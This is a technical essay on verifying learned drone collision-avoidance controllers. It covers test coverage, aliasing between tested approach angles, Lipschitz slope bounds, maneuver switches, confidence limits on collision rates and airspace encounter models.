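*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) uses known physics to try to make training on a few conditions work better. Its method starts from a single training condition and assumes that the designer knows how a small change in that condition would alter the next state and the reward. A drone designer might know, for example, how far a gust of a given strength shifts the drone in a tenth of a second. The method adjusts the next state and reward in each recorded step to match the change, then trains on the altered copy as if it came from the new condition.

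The shift is a straight-line approximation, so it becomes less accurate farther from the training condition. Chapman and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the controller's estimate of future reward is at most proportional to the square of that distance, so the bound is about 500 times as large at 45 units as at 2 units. In a small grid world where they could calculate the exact answer, the error grew roughly with the square of the distance.

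They also tested the method on simulated control tasks, training ten controllers for each. It usually did about as well as sampling nearby conditions directly, and better than training on one condition alone. Exceptions included a simulated cheetah running at the highest target speeds, where ordinary training did best.

The proof requires smoothness, but collision avoidance is not smooth everywhere. For the Buffalo drones, a pass at 1.41 m counts as a collision while one at 1.43 m is safe, so a reward based on collisions jumps at the threshold between them. The theory also assumes that the controller's behavior changes gradually, but the Buffalo controller switches abruptly between changing speed and turning. The method would be easier to justify for a reward based on the distance between the drones and a controller with only one kind of maneuver.

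### Why a grid stops working

The alternative is to train and test on every combination of values, which is practical for one variable but not for five. At the speed of the Buffalo training run, simulating all 60 million encounters in a five-variable grid with 36 values per variable would take about 80 days for a single candidate network. A search over 3,000 candidates would take more than 600 years on the same workstation.

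A designer can test fewer encounters than the full grid contains. Thirty-six well-chosen encounters are enough to use every value of every variable once. Covering every pair of values takes at least 1,296, because any two variables have 36 × 36 combinations. Either set could miss a failure that occurs only with three particular values at once, such as a fast intruder approaching at a shallow angle from slightly above. Faster computers help only a little, since each additional variable multiplies the size of the full grid by 36.

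### Measuring coverage of the intended conditions

Aviation regulators start with the conditions the system is meant to handle, which engineers call its *operational design domain*. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects test data to cover the whole domain, but does not specify how to measure coverage.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose dividing each variable into bins and counting the combinations that contain at least one test point. They apply this to VerticalCAS, a simplified relative of ACAS X that gives climb and descend advice. Its five variables are the relative altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and the previous advice. The chosen bins give 55,296,000 combinations.

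The researchers reduce this to 192,000 combinations by keeping the intruder in level flight and ignoring the previous advice. Their existing data has 1.97 million rows but covers only 6,455 of these combinations, or 3.36 percent. Each covered combination has about 300 rows on average, so the number of rows is a poor measure of a dataset's variety.

They then remove combinations they consider irrelevant, starting with those that cannot lead to a near mid-air collision. For example, with 10 seconds left, an aircraft limited to 3,200 feet per minute can climb or descend about 530 feet, so a level intruder 700 feet above cannot come within 100 feet vertically. They also remove encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. This step is harder to defend, because a faulty controller might reverse the ownship's climb or descent and send it back toward the intruder. After both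 steps, 76,416 combinations remain, and the data covers 2.62 percent of them. The most useful output is the list of combinations missing from the data, which engineers can turn into new tests.

Besides filling the bins, the data should contain different conditions in the right proportions. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two properties using data from a horizontal avoidance system. One variable is the relative heading, the closest equivalent to the approach angle. The data spans the full range of headings and fills 95 percent of the bins, but it is far from the even spread the researchers chose as their target and fails on both of their measures of mismatch.

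One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all bins of P log(P/Q), where P is the target share of a bin and Q is its actual share. A perfect match scores zero, and the researchers treat 0.5 or more as a failure. The relative heading scores 1.16. The other measure, Cramér's V, divides the chi-squared statistic by the number of samples and takes the square root. The relative heading scores 0.56 on this measure, against a failure limit of 0.4. The chi-squared test alone was uninformative because, with so much data, it rejected even a variable that matched its target almost exactly.

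These results depend on the target, which Stefani and colleagues chose by expert judgment. They acknowledge that recorded traffic would provide a better one. They also check each variable separately, so a test in which all shallow encounters were slow and all near-head-on encounters were fast could score perfectly on both angle and speed while leaving out half of the combinations of the two.

When nobody can write down the intended conditions in advance, engineers can try to derive them from recorded data. The simplest way is to draw a convex hull around the data, but this also encloses any gaps. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) instead give each recorded point a bell-shaped zone of influence and count a new condition as familiar if the combined influence there is high enough. To compare the methods,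 they removed one region from the vertical system's data and checked how often each method still accepted points from it. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7 percent of them and the new method 4.2 percent.

The distance from a test encounter to the nearest training encounter is more informative than whether the test lies inside the training range. If a controller trains on encounter angles of 5 to 35 and 75 to 180 degrees, an encounter at 55 degrees is inside the overall range but 20 degrees from the nearest training angle. Calling this test "interpolation" could hide that gap.

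Familiar conditions are not necessarily safe. Christensen and colleagues point out that their method keeps dangerous conditions that appear in the recorded data and excludes harmless ones that are missing from it.

Any coverage figure also depends on which variables the engineers list. The Buffalo test covers 100 percent of the one-degree bins for approach angle. If the intended conditions also include ten bands of speed, the same test covers 10 percent of the combinations. Adding ten bands of altitude difference reduces that to 1 percent. A bin counts as covered once a single encounter falls into it, whether or not the controller behaves correctly there. A successful test at 137 degrees covers its bin, but the drone could still collide at 137.4 degrees.

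## Why does the safety margin oscillate between angles, and can a test miss a collision?

A test can miss a collision between two tested angles if the safety margin changes quickly enough with angle. The best evidence of how quickly it changes is the *margin curve*, which plots the margin against approach angle. In the Buffalo test this curve was uneven, and Behjat and colleagues noticed the oscillation mainly at the larger approach angles, near head-on. They wrote that it "might be an artifact" of training on so few angles, and left the effects of sample size and training settings to future work.

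The paper does not state the detection range used for the curve, which makes the oscillation hard to interpret. It cannot be the required range at each angle, because the separation would then equal the collision threshold everywhere. The curve more likely uses one longer range for all angles. In the idealized geometry, a head-on pair that turns by 28 degrees instead of 30 loses 0.14 m of separation with a detection range of 8 m, and 1.4 m with a range of 50 m. The same dip could therefore come from a small or a large change in the maneuver, depending on the range. The result also holds only for the range used, since a curve that stays above the threshold with a 50 m range may drop below it with an 8 m range.

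### A comparison with the best maneuver at six angles

Behjat and colleagues ran a particle-swarm optimization at six approach angles to see how close the controller came to the best possible maneuver. The optimizer repeatedly adjusted 60 candidate maneuvers toward the best ones found so far, for up to 20 rounds. It had to solve only one angle at a time, and it beat the controller at all six. The controller needed less than 2 m more warning than the optimizer, except at angles above 140 degrees, where the gap was larger.

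A maneuver that takes effect slightly late adds many more meters to the gap near head-on than at a shallow angle, because the drones close faster. They close 2 m in 0.06 seconds head-on and in 0.7 seconds at 10 degrees. The larger gap near head-on therefore does not prove that the network chose much worse maneuvers there. The gap still matters to an operator, because near-head-on encounters determine how good the sensor has to be. Six angles are also too few to show an oscillation.

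### Possible causes

Behjat and colleagues suggest only one cause, sparse training. The other explanations here are inferences from how they built and trained the controller.

Training at 85 and 90 degrees doesn't constrain the network's maneuver at 87. Chapman and colleagues call generalization from a few training conditions impossible unless the problem has some known structure, such as physics that changes gradually. The geometry of the encounters does change gradually with angle, but the training doesn't force the maneuver to do the same. If sparse training causes the dips in the safety margin, they should fall mostly between the training angles. The group's 2022 follow-up is evidence against this explanation because it used the same 5-degree spacing and found that the required detection range varied smoothly with angle. However, it used a different network for a slower drone.

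The training objective, which counts only the worst angle, could also contribute. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) analyzes a similar weakness in training that minimizes the largest *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable score. Learning can stop while performance on other cases could still improve, and the objective does not distinguish between controllers that tie on the worst case. For the Buffalo drones, this leaves the most freedom at the easy angles, but the oscillation appeared near head-on. The comparison with the optimizer partly explains this mismatch, because if the controller needs several meters more warning than necessary at one near-head-on angle, the objective does not penalize it for needing just as much at neighboring angles.

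A third possible cause of the oscillation is the abrupt switch between changing speed and turning. Whether it can explain the oscillation near head-on depends on the missing detection range. In the idealized geometry, a full speed change needs about 16 m of warning at 140 degrees and 57 m at 170 degrees, while a full turn at 140 degrees needs about 6 m. If the detection range was 10 m, the controller must have turned at every tested angle from 140 degrees up, since a speed change would have caused a collision and none occurred in the test. The oscillation there would then have to come from variation in the size of the turn. If the range was 60 m, the controller could have switched back and forth between speed changes and turns without colliding.

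Angle wraparound is a less likely cause of the oscillation. A network that takes an angle as input can treat 179 and −179 degrees as far apart, although they differ by only 2 degrees. This problem has caused failures in networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. The Buffalo network instead takes positions and velocities, which change smoothly as the approach angle passes through 180 degrees.

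### How evenly spaced tests can miss a collision

Any set of evenly spaced tests can miss variation that is faster than the spacing, an effect known as *aliasing*. Suppose the margin in meters at approach angle A is

0.5 − 0.7 sin²(πA/5)

This is an invented curve that repeats every 5 degrees. At each of the 36 training angles the sine is zero and the margin is 0.5 m, so a test at those angles would find nothing wrong. A sweep at every whole degree would find 72 collisions. Replacing πA/5 with πA makes the curve repeat every degree, and the same sweep then finds none:

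| Approach angle | Margin, repeating every 5 degrees | Margin, repeating every degree |
|---|---|---|
| 85 degrees | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
| 86 degrees | 0.26 m | 0.50 m |
| 87 degrees | −0.13 m | 0.50 m |
| 87.5 degrees | −0.20 m | −0.20 m |
| 88 degrees | −0.13 m | 0.50 m |

Both curves are negative over about 36 percent of angles, but the second would still pass all 180 whole-degree tests with half a meter to spare.

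Aliasing can also make a fast oscillation look slow. If the curve repeated every 1.1 degrees, a whole-degree sweep would show gentle waves 11 degrees long. The rises and dips in the Buffalo plot could in principle come from a faster oscillation. That is unlikely if the network is small and its nodes respond smoothly, because its output can then switch between rising and falling only a few times as the angle increases. It is also easy to check by adding tests at irregular angles such as 86.37 degrees. Twenty angles chosen at random would miss every dip in the invented curve only about once in 7,000 attempts.

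Irregular spacing does not help much in finding a single narrow dip in the safety margin. If the drones collide only in a zone 0.2 degrees wide, and that zone is equally likely to be anywhere, a whole-degree sweep has a 20 percent chance of hitting it and 180 random angles have an 18 percent chance. To rule out such a zone, an engineer needs to know something about how the margin varies between the tested angles.

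### What a limit on the slope guarantees

One useful thing to know is how steep the curve can be. Suppose the margin never changes by more than L meters per degree. Mathematicians call such a function *Lipschitz continuous* and L its *Lipschitz constant*. Two tests h degrees apart give margins m₁ and m₂. At a point x degrees past the first test, the margin m must satisfy both

m ≥ m₁ − Lx

m ≥ m₂ − L(h − x)

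Adding the two lines removes x, and dividing by 2 gives

m ≥ (m₁ + m₂)/2 − Lh/2

If both tests have margins of 0.3 m, every angle between them is safe as long as Lh/2 is less than 0.3 m. This requires L to be below 0.6 m per degree when the tests are 1 degree apart, and below 0.12 m per degree when they are 5 degrees apart.

A simple controller stays well within these limits. If both drones always make a full left turn, their separation in the idealized geometry changes by less than 0.015 m per degree of approach angle, whatever the detection range. Tests 5 degrees apart would then be enough if every margin were at least 0.04 m. With a learned controller, the separation can change faster because the maneuver also varies with approach angle. Near head-on, with a detection range of 8 m, each extra degree of turn adds about 0.07 m of separation. For the separation to change by 0.6 m per degree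 of approach angle, the controller would have to change its turn by more than 8 degrees for each of those degrees. With a detection range of 50 m, a change of less than 1 degree would be enough.

The same reasoning shows where to test next. Gokcesu and Gokcesu (2021), in *Regret Analysis of Global Optimization in Univariate Functions with Lipschitz Derivatives*, derive both the bound and the point where the curve could be lowest, which is h/2 + (m₁ − m₂)/(2L) degrees past the first test. If L is 0.6 and two tests one degree apart give margins of 0.5 and 0.1 m, that point is 0.83 degrees past the first test, close to the second, and the margin there could be as low as zero. The Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm always tests the point where the bound is lowest. On a margin curve, it would concentrate the simulations where the margins are small, and could stop once the bound was positive everywhere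 or a test ended in a collision.

### Why a measured slope is not enough

The guarantee depends on the Lipschitz constant L. *Every Call is Precious* (2025), a paper on optimizing unknown functions, notes that many practical functions have such a constant but that its exact value is rarely available. Estimating L from the steepest change between neighboring tests can give too low a value. For the invented curve that repeats every degree, all 180 whole-degree margins are equal, so the estimate is zero, although the true maximum slope is 2.2 m per degree.

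A safety argument needs an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, which more careful statistics cannot provide. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, points out that samples cannot give an upper bound unless they cover every point, because the steepest place may be among the points left out. They can give a lower bound, which approaches the true value as the samples accumulate.

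Engineers still use estimates of the Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026), which deals with railway power supplies, checks a stability condition on a grid. It requires the condition to hold by at least the estimated constant times the largest distance from any point to its nearest grid point. If the estimate is too low, the condition can still fail between grid points.

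It is safer to derive the constant from how the system is built. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) assumes known constants for the controller and the system's motion, and proves that slightly stricter checks at finitely many points then cover the whole region between them. A designer can limit the controller's constant during training. *TACO* (2025), a method for acrobatic drone flight, calculates after each training update how much each layer of the network can magnify a change in its input, and scales down the weights of any layer that exceeds a set limit k. A network with n layers can then magnify a change by at most kⁿ, apart from fixed scaling at the input and output.

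This bound is reliable but can be very loose. Four layers with a limit of 2 each give a bound of 16, even if the layers never reach their limits together. The bound also covers only the maneuver, so to get a limit on the margin, the engineer must combine it with how fast the network's inputs change with approach angle and how strongly the maneuver affects the separation.

### Why the bound fails at a switch of maneuver

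No finite L is valid across an abrupt switch between maneuvers. In the idealized geometry with a detection range of 8 m, suppose the controller makes a full speed change at angles below 96.9 degrees and a full left turn at 96.9 degrees and above. The margin is 0.02 m at 96 degrees and 1.33 m at 97 degrees. On either side of the switch, it changes by less than 0.03 m per degree. With L set to 0.03 m per degree, the formula gives a minimum margin of 0.66 m between the two tests. But the speed change stops preventing a collision at about 96.7 degrees, so the drones collide between that angle and the switch.

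The engineer can detect the problem by recording the maneuver at each test along with the margin. The controller changes speed at 96 degrees and turns at 97, so it must switch somewhere between those angles. *Bisection* locates the switch by repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half whose endpoints have different maneuvers. The controller changes speed at 96.5 degrees and again at 96.75, where the margin falls about a millimeter short and the drones collide. Ten halvings locate the switch to within a thousandth of a degree. The engineer can then apply the slope bound separately on each side of it.

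Another shortcut is to simulate both maneuvers at both angles. If a speed change and a turn are each safe at 96 and 97 degrees, and the slope bound covers each of them in between, then it doesn't matter where the controller switches. Here the speed change would fail at 97 degrees, immediately revealing the risk.

Bisection can find a switch between maneuvers only if it starts from two tests with different maneuvers. If a controller turns at 120 and 121 degrees but changes speed from 120.3 to 120.6, tests at whole degrees miss the switch. In the same geometry, a speed change between 120.3 and 120.6 degrees falls about half a meter short of the required separation. An engineer can also plot the network output that selects the maneuver, which changes when the output crosses 0.5. A hidden switch is unlikely if the output is 0.9 at both angles, but an output of 0.51 at both is a reason to test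 more angles between them.

Hand-written controllers also have switches, but their designers know where the switches are. The plane-based rule that Callari and colleagues tested for the Amazon drone uses the plane containing the two flight directions to choose which way to move. When the flight directions are within 3 degrees of parallel or of directly opposite, that plane is poorly defined, so the rule moves the drone vertically instead. This makes no difference if both aircraft fly level, because the normal rule also moves the drone up or down. But if an oncoming intruder descends along the same track, the normal rule moves the drone sideways. The direction of the maneuver therefore changes by 90 degrees when the descent angle crosses 3 degrees, and a tester can place encounters on both sides of that threshold.

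### Experiments that would separate the causes

The easiest checks need no new training. Plotting the Buffalo network's three outputs against approach angle would show whether the dips coincide with switches or with changes in the size of the maneuver. Running the fixed 30-degree left turn in the same simulator would show whether the controller causes the oscillation. If the safety margin also oscillated with the fixed turn, the cause would be the simulated paths or the separation calculation.

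Further experiments would train new controllers. The random choices in the search depend on a starting number called the *seed*, so each setting needs runs with several seeds to separate its effect from chance.

| Experiment | One possible result | The opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original training with several seeds | The dips move, so they depend on chance in the search | The dips stay in place, which points to the geometry, the objective or the simulator |
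| Train at every whole degree | The oscillation shrinks, as expected if sparse training caused it | It remains, so sparse training is not the main cause |
| Penalize differences in maneuver between neighboring angles | The curve becomes smooth with no increase in the required range, so the variation served no purpose | The required range increases, so some of the variation was useful |
| Allow only turns | The oscillation disappears, which implicates the switch | It remains, so the size of the turn must vary |

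The whole-degree experiment adds training angles but still bases the reward only on the worst one, so the curve could remain uneven even if sparse training had contributed to the unevenness. A separate set of runs that adds a small reward for shorter ranges at all angles would directly test the objective's effect on the curve.

At the original speed of 3.5 hours per run, running five seeds for each row of the table would take about six days on the 2019 workstation. Most of that time would go to the whole-degree training, which simulates five times as many angles.

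### Smoother controllers

Research on smooth controllers mostly aims to stop robots from jittering. In *LipsNet++*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute fluctuating actions to noise in the observations and to controllers that are not smooth. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) shows why the second cause matters, using a simulated pendulum kept upright by a controller. Sharp changes in the action were optimal when nothing disturbed the pendulum. Under small, deliberately harmful errors, the controller without a slope limit could no longer keep it upright, while one with a limit succeeded with minor swaying.

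Designers can build the limit into the network or add a penalty during training. Kwak and Hwang (2026) note in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* that built-in limits often add computation in flight, while penalties add it only during training. They also warn that using one limit for all situations can rule out the best controller, because some situations need a faster response than others.

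Kwak and Hwang's survey separates smoothness over time from smoothness across similar states. Only smoothness across states affects the margin curve, because the Buffalo controller makes a single decision in each encounter. Many recent penalties still would not help. Kwak and Hwang's own method treats states as similar if they can follow from the same previous state, and an encounter at 137 degrees never leads to one at 138. An older method, CAPS, is better suited to smoothing the margin curve because it adds random noise to a state and penalizes the change in action. For the Buffalo controller, the noise could shift the approach angle by up to 2.5 degrees, which would cover the gaps between the training angles.

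Averaging such a penalty can leave a few steep places almost untouched. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, found this to be one of three faults in an earlier method, and replaced the average with

T ln Σ exp(pᵢ/T)

where pᵢ is the penalty at sample i and T is the average penalty. Suppose nine samples have a penalty of 0.1 and one has 1.1, so that T is 0.2. An ordinary average gives the bad sample 10 percent of the total weight, and this formula gives it 94 percent. With this and two other changes, the new method made motion smoother on all three simulated tasks, under both learning algorithms and with 20 seeds each. It also improved task performance in all but one of the six combinations. On another task, which rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for moving as fast as possible, stronger smoothing reduced performance. The results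 on jitter do not show how much the method would flatten a margin curve, but a narrow dip between two angles is the kind of local problem that an average hides.

Smoothing can also create collisions. Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that some avoidance tasks have no safe continuous controller. In their example, a car must pass an obstacle in the middle of the road. It should steer left if it starts left of center and right if it starts right of center. As the starting position shifts from left to right, a continuous controller's steering must pass through straight ahead, so from some starting position the car hits the obstacle. In another of their tasks, a vehicle approaches from the side, and the car must either speed up and pass first or slow down and yield.

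The dangerous starting positions in the car example lay within a centimeter of the center line. One of the continuous controllers appeared safe in the standard evaluation, which used a limited number of random starts. The researchers also ran a warehouse robot at 0.3 m/s toward a square obstacle. The robot avoided the obstacle when it started to one side but hit it when it started from the center. With a controller that switched abruptly, it avoided the obstacle from every starting position.

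The Buffalo maneuvers can conflict in the same way. At 55 degrees, a full speed change and a full left turn are equally strong, and they rotate the relative velocity in the same direction or in opposite directions depending on which drone slows down. If the directions are opposite, a smooth blend of half a turn and half a speed change leaves almost no net rotation. With a detection range of 8 m, the drones would then pass about 0.1 m apart, while either full maneuver would keep them more than 3 m apart. A designer should therefore smooth the size of each maneuver separately, keep the switch between them abrupt, and test on both sides of the switch.

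### Reporting the margin curve

A collision count does not distinguish a pass by 1 cm from a pass by 2 m. Readers know about the oscillation only because Behjat and colleagues plotted the separation at all 180 angles. The smallest margin and the angle where it occurs are especially important. Together, the smallest margin and the test spacing determine how steeply the separation could change with angle before a collision might occur between two tested angles. To use the smallest margin, a reader also needs the detection range, the collision threshold and the maneuver chosen at each angle.

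Large simulation studies often don't report the safety margin. Callari and colleagues score each of their 10,000 encounters only as a collision or not. When they cut the vertical room to maneuver from 30 m to 15 m, collisions under the plane-based rule more than tripled, because this rule mostly sends the drone up or down. Collisions hardly increased under the rule that steers away from the intruder's predicted position. The yes-or-no scores from the 30 m experiment did not reveal this difference. Recording the margin and vertical movement in each encounter could have shown beforehand how many safe passes needed more than 15 m of height.

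## What collision rate do the test results support?

The Buffalo controller had no collisions at the 144 held-out angles, but this result can't be used to estimate how often the drone would collide in service. That estimate would require test encounters chosen to reflect the traffic the drone will meet, and an evenly spaced sweep of angles doesn't reflect that traffic.

### What a collision-free random test supports

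Suppose a tester draws n encounters independently and at random from the traffic a drone will meet, and the controller collides in a fraction p of all such encounters. Its chance of getting through the whole test without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would give a clean result less than a 5 percent chance. The largest value that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

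p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 144 encounters produce no collisions, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the collision rate is 2.1 percent, so the test cannot distinguish a perfect controller from one that collides about once in 49 encounters. For a large number of encounters, n, with no collisions, the limit is close to 3/n.

| Random encounters without a collision | Upper limit on the collision rate |
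|---|---|
| 36 | 8.0% |
| 144 | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Supporting a collision-rate limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without a collision. If one encounter ends in a collision, the same limit takes about 47,000 encounters in total. A simple simulator can run either number. At the speed of the Buffalo training run, 30,000 encounters would take less than an hour.

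The formula does not depend on the number of variables, so 30,000 random encounters without a collision support the same limit whether they differ only in angle or also in speed, height and 20 other variables. A full grid over five variables would need 60 million encounters. However, the limit applies only to the average collision rate over all encounters, which can be very low even if the controller always collides in one rare kind of encounter.

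When a random test produces collisions, the same reasoning gives a range for the collision rate. *Adaptive Genomic Evolution of Neural Network Topologies (AGENT)* (2019), the source of the Buffalo group's five-variable test, reports that the 200 unseen encounters came from the same distribution as the training encounters. With 8 collisions in 200 encounters, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 7.7 percent. A true rate of 1.7 percent would produce 8 or more collisions in only 2.5 percent of such tests, and a true rate of 7.7 percent would produce 8 or fewer equally rarely. The interval applies to encounters from the researchers' distribution, which may not resemble real traffic.

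### Why the formula does not fit an evenly spaced sweep

Behjat and colleagues fixed their test angles in advance, so running the same controller at those angles again would give the same results. The 2.1 percent limit does not apply because it relies on the probability of a run without collisions, and fixed angles give no such probability to calculate. The invented margin curve that repeats every degree shows how wrong the limit could be. A sweep at whole degrees misses all the collisions on that curve, while a test at 144 random angles would almost certainly find one.

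A sweep can support a tighter limit than random tests, though, if an engineer has good reason to believe that any angles at which the controller collides form a single continuous zone. Under that assumption, if a sweep at every whole degree produces no collisions, any such zone must fit between two neighboring tests. It is therefore less than 1 degree wide, or under 0.6 percent of the range, whereas 180 random angles with no collisions would support a limit of 1.7 percent.

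A tester can keep most of the even coverage without that assumption by dividing the range into 180 one-degree bins and testing one random angle in each. If the controller collides over a fraction pᵢ of bin i, the chance that all 180 tests avoid a collision is the product of the terms (1 − pᵢ). That product is never larger than (1 − p)¹⁸⁰, where p is the average of the pᵢ. The 1.7 percent limit therefore still holds, and neighboring test angles are never more than 2 degrees apart.

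### How often each approach angle occurs

Even then, the limit would apply to a share of angles. To get a share of encounters, the tester has to know how common each angle is.

Take drones that all fly at speed v in random directions, spread evenly over an area at one height. Relative to the ownship, an intruder moves with velocity w. The intruders that will pass within a distance D of the ownship during a time t start out in a strip 2D wide and |w|t long. The number of encounters is therefore proportional to the closing speed |w|, which is 2v sin(A/2). Because the directions are random, every approach angle A is equally common among the drones in the area, so the share of encounters at each angle is proportional to sin(A/2). Integrating from an angle A₀ up to 180 degrees and dividing by the integral over the full range gives

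share of encounters above A₀ = cos(A₀/2)

For 140 degrees this is cos 70°, or 34 percent. A uniform sweep puts only 40 of its 180 tests there, or 22 percent.

| Approach angle | Share of a uniform sweep | Share of encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 degrees | 22% | 6% |
| 40 to 90 degrees | 28% | 23% |
| 90 to 140 degrees | 28% | 37% |
| 140 to 180 degrees | 22% | 34% |

Half of all encounters have an approach angle above 120 degrees. A controller that collided at every angle from 150 to 160 degrees, and only there, would collide in 5.6 percent of tests in a uniform sweep of angles but in 8.5 percent of encounters. If it collided from 10 to 20 degrees instead, the sweep result would still be 5.6 percent, but only 1.1 percent of encounters would end in a collision.

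For the Buffalo controller, the sweep gives too little weight to angles above 140 degrees, where the controller compared worst with the optimizer, and too much to the four held-out angles below the training range. Angles under 5 degrees make up only about 0.1 percent of encounters. A tester can correct this by weighting each result by sin(A/2), or by drawing a random number u between 0 and 1 and testing at the angle 2 arccos u.

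Random flight directions are an assumption. On a two-way route where all drones fly at the same speed, drones heading the same way never close on each other, so every encounter is head-on. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) notes more generally that measures against collision risk depend strongly on the distribution of encounter geometries.

### From encounters to flight hours

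The strip also gives the encounter rate. The closing speed averages 4v/π over all directions, or 21 m/s for the Buffalo drones. With a collision threshold of 1.42 m and one other drone per square kilometer at the same height, the ownship would be on a collision course about once every 4.6 hours. If its controller failed in 2.1 percent of those encounters, the ownship would collide about once every 220 flight hours.

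Katz and colleagues put the collision rate of general aviation in the United States at about one per 4 million flight hours, and that of jet transports worldwide at about one per 650 million. To match general aviation in the imagined traffic, the controller could fail only about once in 870,000 encounters. Supporting that limit would take roughly 2.6 million random encounters without a failure. Flight planning and height separation would prevent many encounters, so fewer tests would be needed, but 144 encounters without a failure would still be far too few.

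Direct simulation becomes impractical at lower collision rates. Katz and colleagues give the example of a one-in-a-billion event, which takes billions of simulated encounters to estimate reliably. Engineers then use methods that make dangerous encounters more frequent in the simulation and correct the estimated rate to account for the change.

### Encounter models

An *encounter model* replaces the assumption of random directions with a probability distribution over encounters, fitted to recorded or simulated traffic. According to Katz and colleagues, engineers build one by searching radar tracks for pairs of aircraft that came close to each other, extracting variables such as altitude and speed, and fitting a joint distribution that preserves the correlations between them. Aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, for example, so a model that drew altitude and speed independently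 would put too many fast aircraft near the ground.

Many encounter models use two Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each variable depends on the others. One network sets the starting state of an encounter. The other updates that state step by step, so that the simulated aircraft turn, climb and accelerate about as often as real ones. The models that engineers updated before developing ACAS X used nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States.

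*Correlated* encounter models generate both aircraft together, because an air traffic controller who moves one aircraft often moves the other. *Uncorrelated* models generate each aircraft separately, which suits pilots who fly by sight without a controller's instructions. A small drone at low altitude mostly meets this uncorrelated traffic. *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021) compares MIT Lincoln Laboratory's uncorrelated models to advise designers which one to use for low-altitude drones and whether helicopters need a separate model.

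Designers can use the same models in training. Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to correct an existing avoidance system for crowded airspace. They drew the angles at which intruders entered the ownship's sensing range from the distribution in one million encounters from a Lincoln Laboratory model. Training therefore included the most encounters at the angles from which intruders most often arrive. The Buffalo study, also from 2019, used one encounter per training angle and scored only the worst encounter.

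Encounters between two drones are harder to model because there is no comparable radar record of small drones. Katz and colleagues note that one model for small unmanned aircraft uses maps of infrastructure, and that engineers may have to rely on expert judgment for new types of aircraft. A confidence limit does not account for errors in such a model. If the model leaves out drones that follow each other along a power line, a million collision-free encounters drawn from it provide no evidence about that situation.

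### Near mid-air collisions

Actual collisions are rare even in simulation, so aviation studies usually count near mid-air collisions, using the 500-foot and 100-foot limits given earlier. *A quantitatively derived NMAC analog for smaller unmanned aircraft systems* (2020) explains that this makes the statistics more robust. In the strip calculation for random traffic at one height, the number of passes within a given distance is proportional to that distance, so passes within 152.4 m (500 feet) are 107 times as common as passes within the Buffalo threshold of 1.42 m. Counting near mid-air collisions also lets a simulator treat the aircraft as points.

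The limits come from crewed aviation. In *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation*, Vinogradov, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trace them to a 1969 study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which used pilots' reported distances for about 4,500 near misses in 1968. Vinogradov and colleagues argue that the volume these limits define is so large that it exaggerates the danger between two drones with wingspans of a meter or less. Lincoln Laboratory researchers have proposed a smaller volume for drones, measuring about 15 m horizontally, which is twice the largest drone wingspan in their database.

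Vinogradov and colleagues would calculate the distance separately for each pair of drones by adding the two wingspans, the errors in each drone's estimated position, and the distance the drones travel between position broadcasts. The total can be much larger than the drones. At the Buffalo speed, a drone moves almost 17 m between broadcasts one second apart, about 12 times the study's collision threshold.

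Katz and colleagues report an estimated chance of less than 0.1 that a near mid-air collision is also an actual collision. An avoidance system can change that chance. For example, a system that moves the aircraft a short distance may prevent most actual collisions but almost none of the near mid-air collisions.

### The risk ratio and induced collisions

The *risk ratio* is the number of collisions with the avoidance system divided by the number without it, on the same encounters. A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and 0 means no collisions remain. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of about 0.13) when one aircraft carries it, and by a factor of about 62 (a risk ratio of about 0.016) when both do and the pilots follow its instructions.

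Every simulated encounter falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it ends in a collision without the system and with it. Two of these groups contain the collisions that remain when the system is in use. In one, the aircraft would have collided anyway. The other contains *induced collisions*, which happen only because the avoidance system maneuvered. The risk ratio is then

(unresolved + induced) / (unresolved + avoided)

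where "unresolved" counts the encounters that end in a collision either way.

In the Buffalo sweep, the drones are on a collision course in every encounter. There are 180 collisions without avoidance and none with it, so the risk ratio is zero. But the sweep could not have revealed an induced collision, because it contains no encounter in which the drones would have passed safely on their own. A controller that reacts to a false alarm by turning into a passing drone could have the same result.

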